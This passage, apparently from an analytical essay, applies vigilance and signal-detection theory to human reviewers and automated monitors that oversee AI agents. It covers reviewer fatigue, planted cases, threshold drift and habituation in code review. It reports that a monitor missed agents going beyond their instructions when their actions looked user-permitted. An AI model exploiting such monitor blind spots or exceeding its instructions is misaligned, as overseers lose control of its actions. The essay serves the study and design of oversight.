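| Strict criterion | Stated cost of misses | Penalties changed the criterion in Levine's experiment but not in Guralnick's | Inference from mixed evidence |
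| Lapses | Breaks | Helton and Russell's students recovered after less than two minutes of rest | Inference |
| Lapses | Rotation | Mackworth's men stayed efficient when they alternated every half hour | Inference |
| Lapses | Required responses | Skinner and colleagues' participants left more items unanswered over time, which showed when they had stopped responding | Inference, and no evidence that it prevents lapses |

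Planted cases have the best theoretical support. When only one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 who makes as few errors as possible catches about 6% of the harmful ones. If the employer adds 20 planted cases per thousand requests and the reviewer adjusts to the new rate, the reviewer catches about 38% while refusing fewer than 0.3% of harmless requests. Real reviewers will not follow the formula exactly, and the benefit disappears if they learn to recognise the planted cases. Planted cases also do little for reviewers who have stopped reading, unless the employer tells them what they missed.

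Feedback should cover false alarms as well as misses. Reviewers who hear only about harmful requests they approved could learn to refuse too often, which would give users more reason to turn the prompts off.

Telling reviewers the consequences of a miss is useful because the best criterion is more lenient when those consequences are serious, but it may work only if the reviewer cares about them. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment by Massar and colleagues in which rewards for good performance helped people do better and stay engaged longer in a vigilance task. This fits Esterman and colleagues' finding that the threat of a large loss could prevent the decline. Rewarding speed would probably have the opposite effect.

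Requiring a response is less promising than it sounds. Permission prompts already require one, and reviewers can give it without paying attention because the answer is almost always the same. It would be better to require an answer that depends on the content, such as the names of the files a command will delete. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Nobody has tested whether either step keeps reviewers attentive for hours, and reviewers may come to do both out of habit.

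Showing fewer prompts might also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and concludes that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. Anthropic's figures fit this, since testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early on as after 50 prompts. But the model assumes that people judge each request better when they see fewer of them, which Yan's participants did not do.

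A second reviewer helps only if the rule for combining the reviewers' decisions suits rare signals. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when these made up a tenth of the images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because when everyone is reluctant to report, the majority outvotes the few who do. For AI agents, it would be safer to let one reviewer's refusal stop an action until someone investigates, although this would also produce more false alarms.

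### Automated monitors

Software that checks every action avoids some of these problems. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and this rate did not change with session length. A monitor with fixed weights (one that nobody retrains or alters) does not tire or become bored.

But the people who run the monitor can change how much evidence it needs before it blocks an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a fast filter alone and for the full system, which adds a second, more careful check of whatever the filter flags.

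| Version | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.88 | −0.07 |
| Filter and second check | 83% | 0.4% | 3.61 | 0.85 |

With the second check, the system blocks 40 out of 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850, but it lets through 17% of harmful actions instead of 6.6%. The higher d′ suggests that the second check adds some discrimination as well as a stricter criterion, but both values are rough because the test included only 52 harmful actions.

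Operators who receive complaints about interruptions could raise the monitor's threshold a little each month. The hit rate would then fall over the year, much as it does for a person on a long watch, even though the monitor's weights had not changed. With a record of every threshold change, the operators could trace the decline to their own decisions.

A fixed monitor can also miss more when misbehaviour becomes harder to recognise. The full system missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data but 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In many of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. If agents' mistakes came to look more like what their users had asked for, the monitor's d′ would fall even without fatigue.

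### When an institution or the public becomes less alarmed

Code review over several months is an intermediate case between one reviewer's long session and a change in how an institution responds. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over seven months. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so people had not simply become more lenient about all code.

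The researchers think reviewers were probably approving out of habit. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents were updated during the study. If the code improved, careful reviewers should have approved more of it and found less to comment on. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and found no decline in four measures of how varied, specific and useful the comments were. This is some evidence against a general loss of care, but the measures don't cover reviews without comments.

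The same uncertainty applies when an institution or the public starts to react less strongly to AI misbehaviour. To find the cause, researchers would need comparable incidents from different times, agreement about which ones deserved alarm, and repeated measures of the same people or similar samples. Agreement is often the hardest of these to get, because experts may dispute for years whether an incident was a warning or a harmless error.

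Suppose half of the reported incidents are serious, and an institution at first raises the alarm over 80% of the serious ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| What changes | Alarm at serious incidents | Alarm at harmless incidents | Alarm at all reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 5% | 43% |
| Only a fifth of the incidents are now serious | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Better evidence rules out more harmless cases | 80% | 1% | 41% |
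| Serious incidents become harder to recognise | 65% | 5% | 35% |
| The institution requires more evidence | 65% | 1.8% | 33% |
| The institution overlooks 18.75% of reports | 65% | 4.1% | 35% |

Alarm falls most when incidents become milder, although the institution is judging them as well as before. Better evidence also lowers alarm slightly, and in that case the institution's judgement has improved. The last three rows are almost identical in the final column, which is often all that an outside observer can see, but only one of them involves inattention. When serious incidents become harder to recognise, discrimination falls even though the watcher is just as alert.

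Some parts of vigilance theory apply to institutions better than others. The formula for the best cutoff applies to any decision-maker who weighs misses against false alarms, so an agency that learns that most reports are harmless has a reason to demand more evidence. Lapses loosely correspond to periods when officials or newspapers are busy with something else. Resource depletion has no clear counterpart, because a ministry can hire new staff and the public does not use up a store of attention by following the news for a year. We can therefore learn little about keeping an institution alert from remedies that work on one tired person, such as a short rest.

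It is also unclear whether public concern has fallen. US polls have generally found more people worried about AI than enthusiastic about it, but that alone does not show whether concern is rising or falling.

Such polls usually measure attitudes to AI in general, and a person can worry about AI while ignoring the latest report of misbehaviour. A pollster could measure reactions to incidents directly by describing the same set, some serious and some harmless, to a new sample of people each year. If alarm fell equally for both kinds, people would probably have become harder to alarm. A fall for the serious incidents alone would suggest that they were getting worse at telling the two apart.
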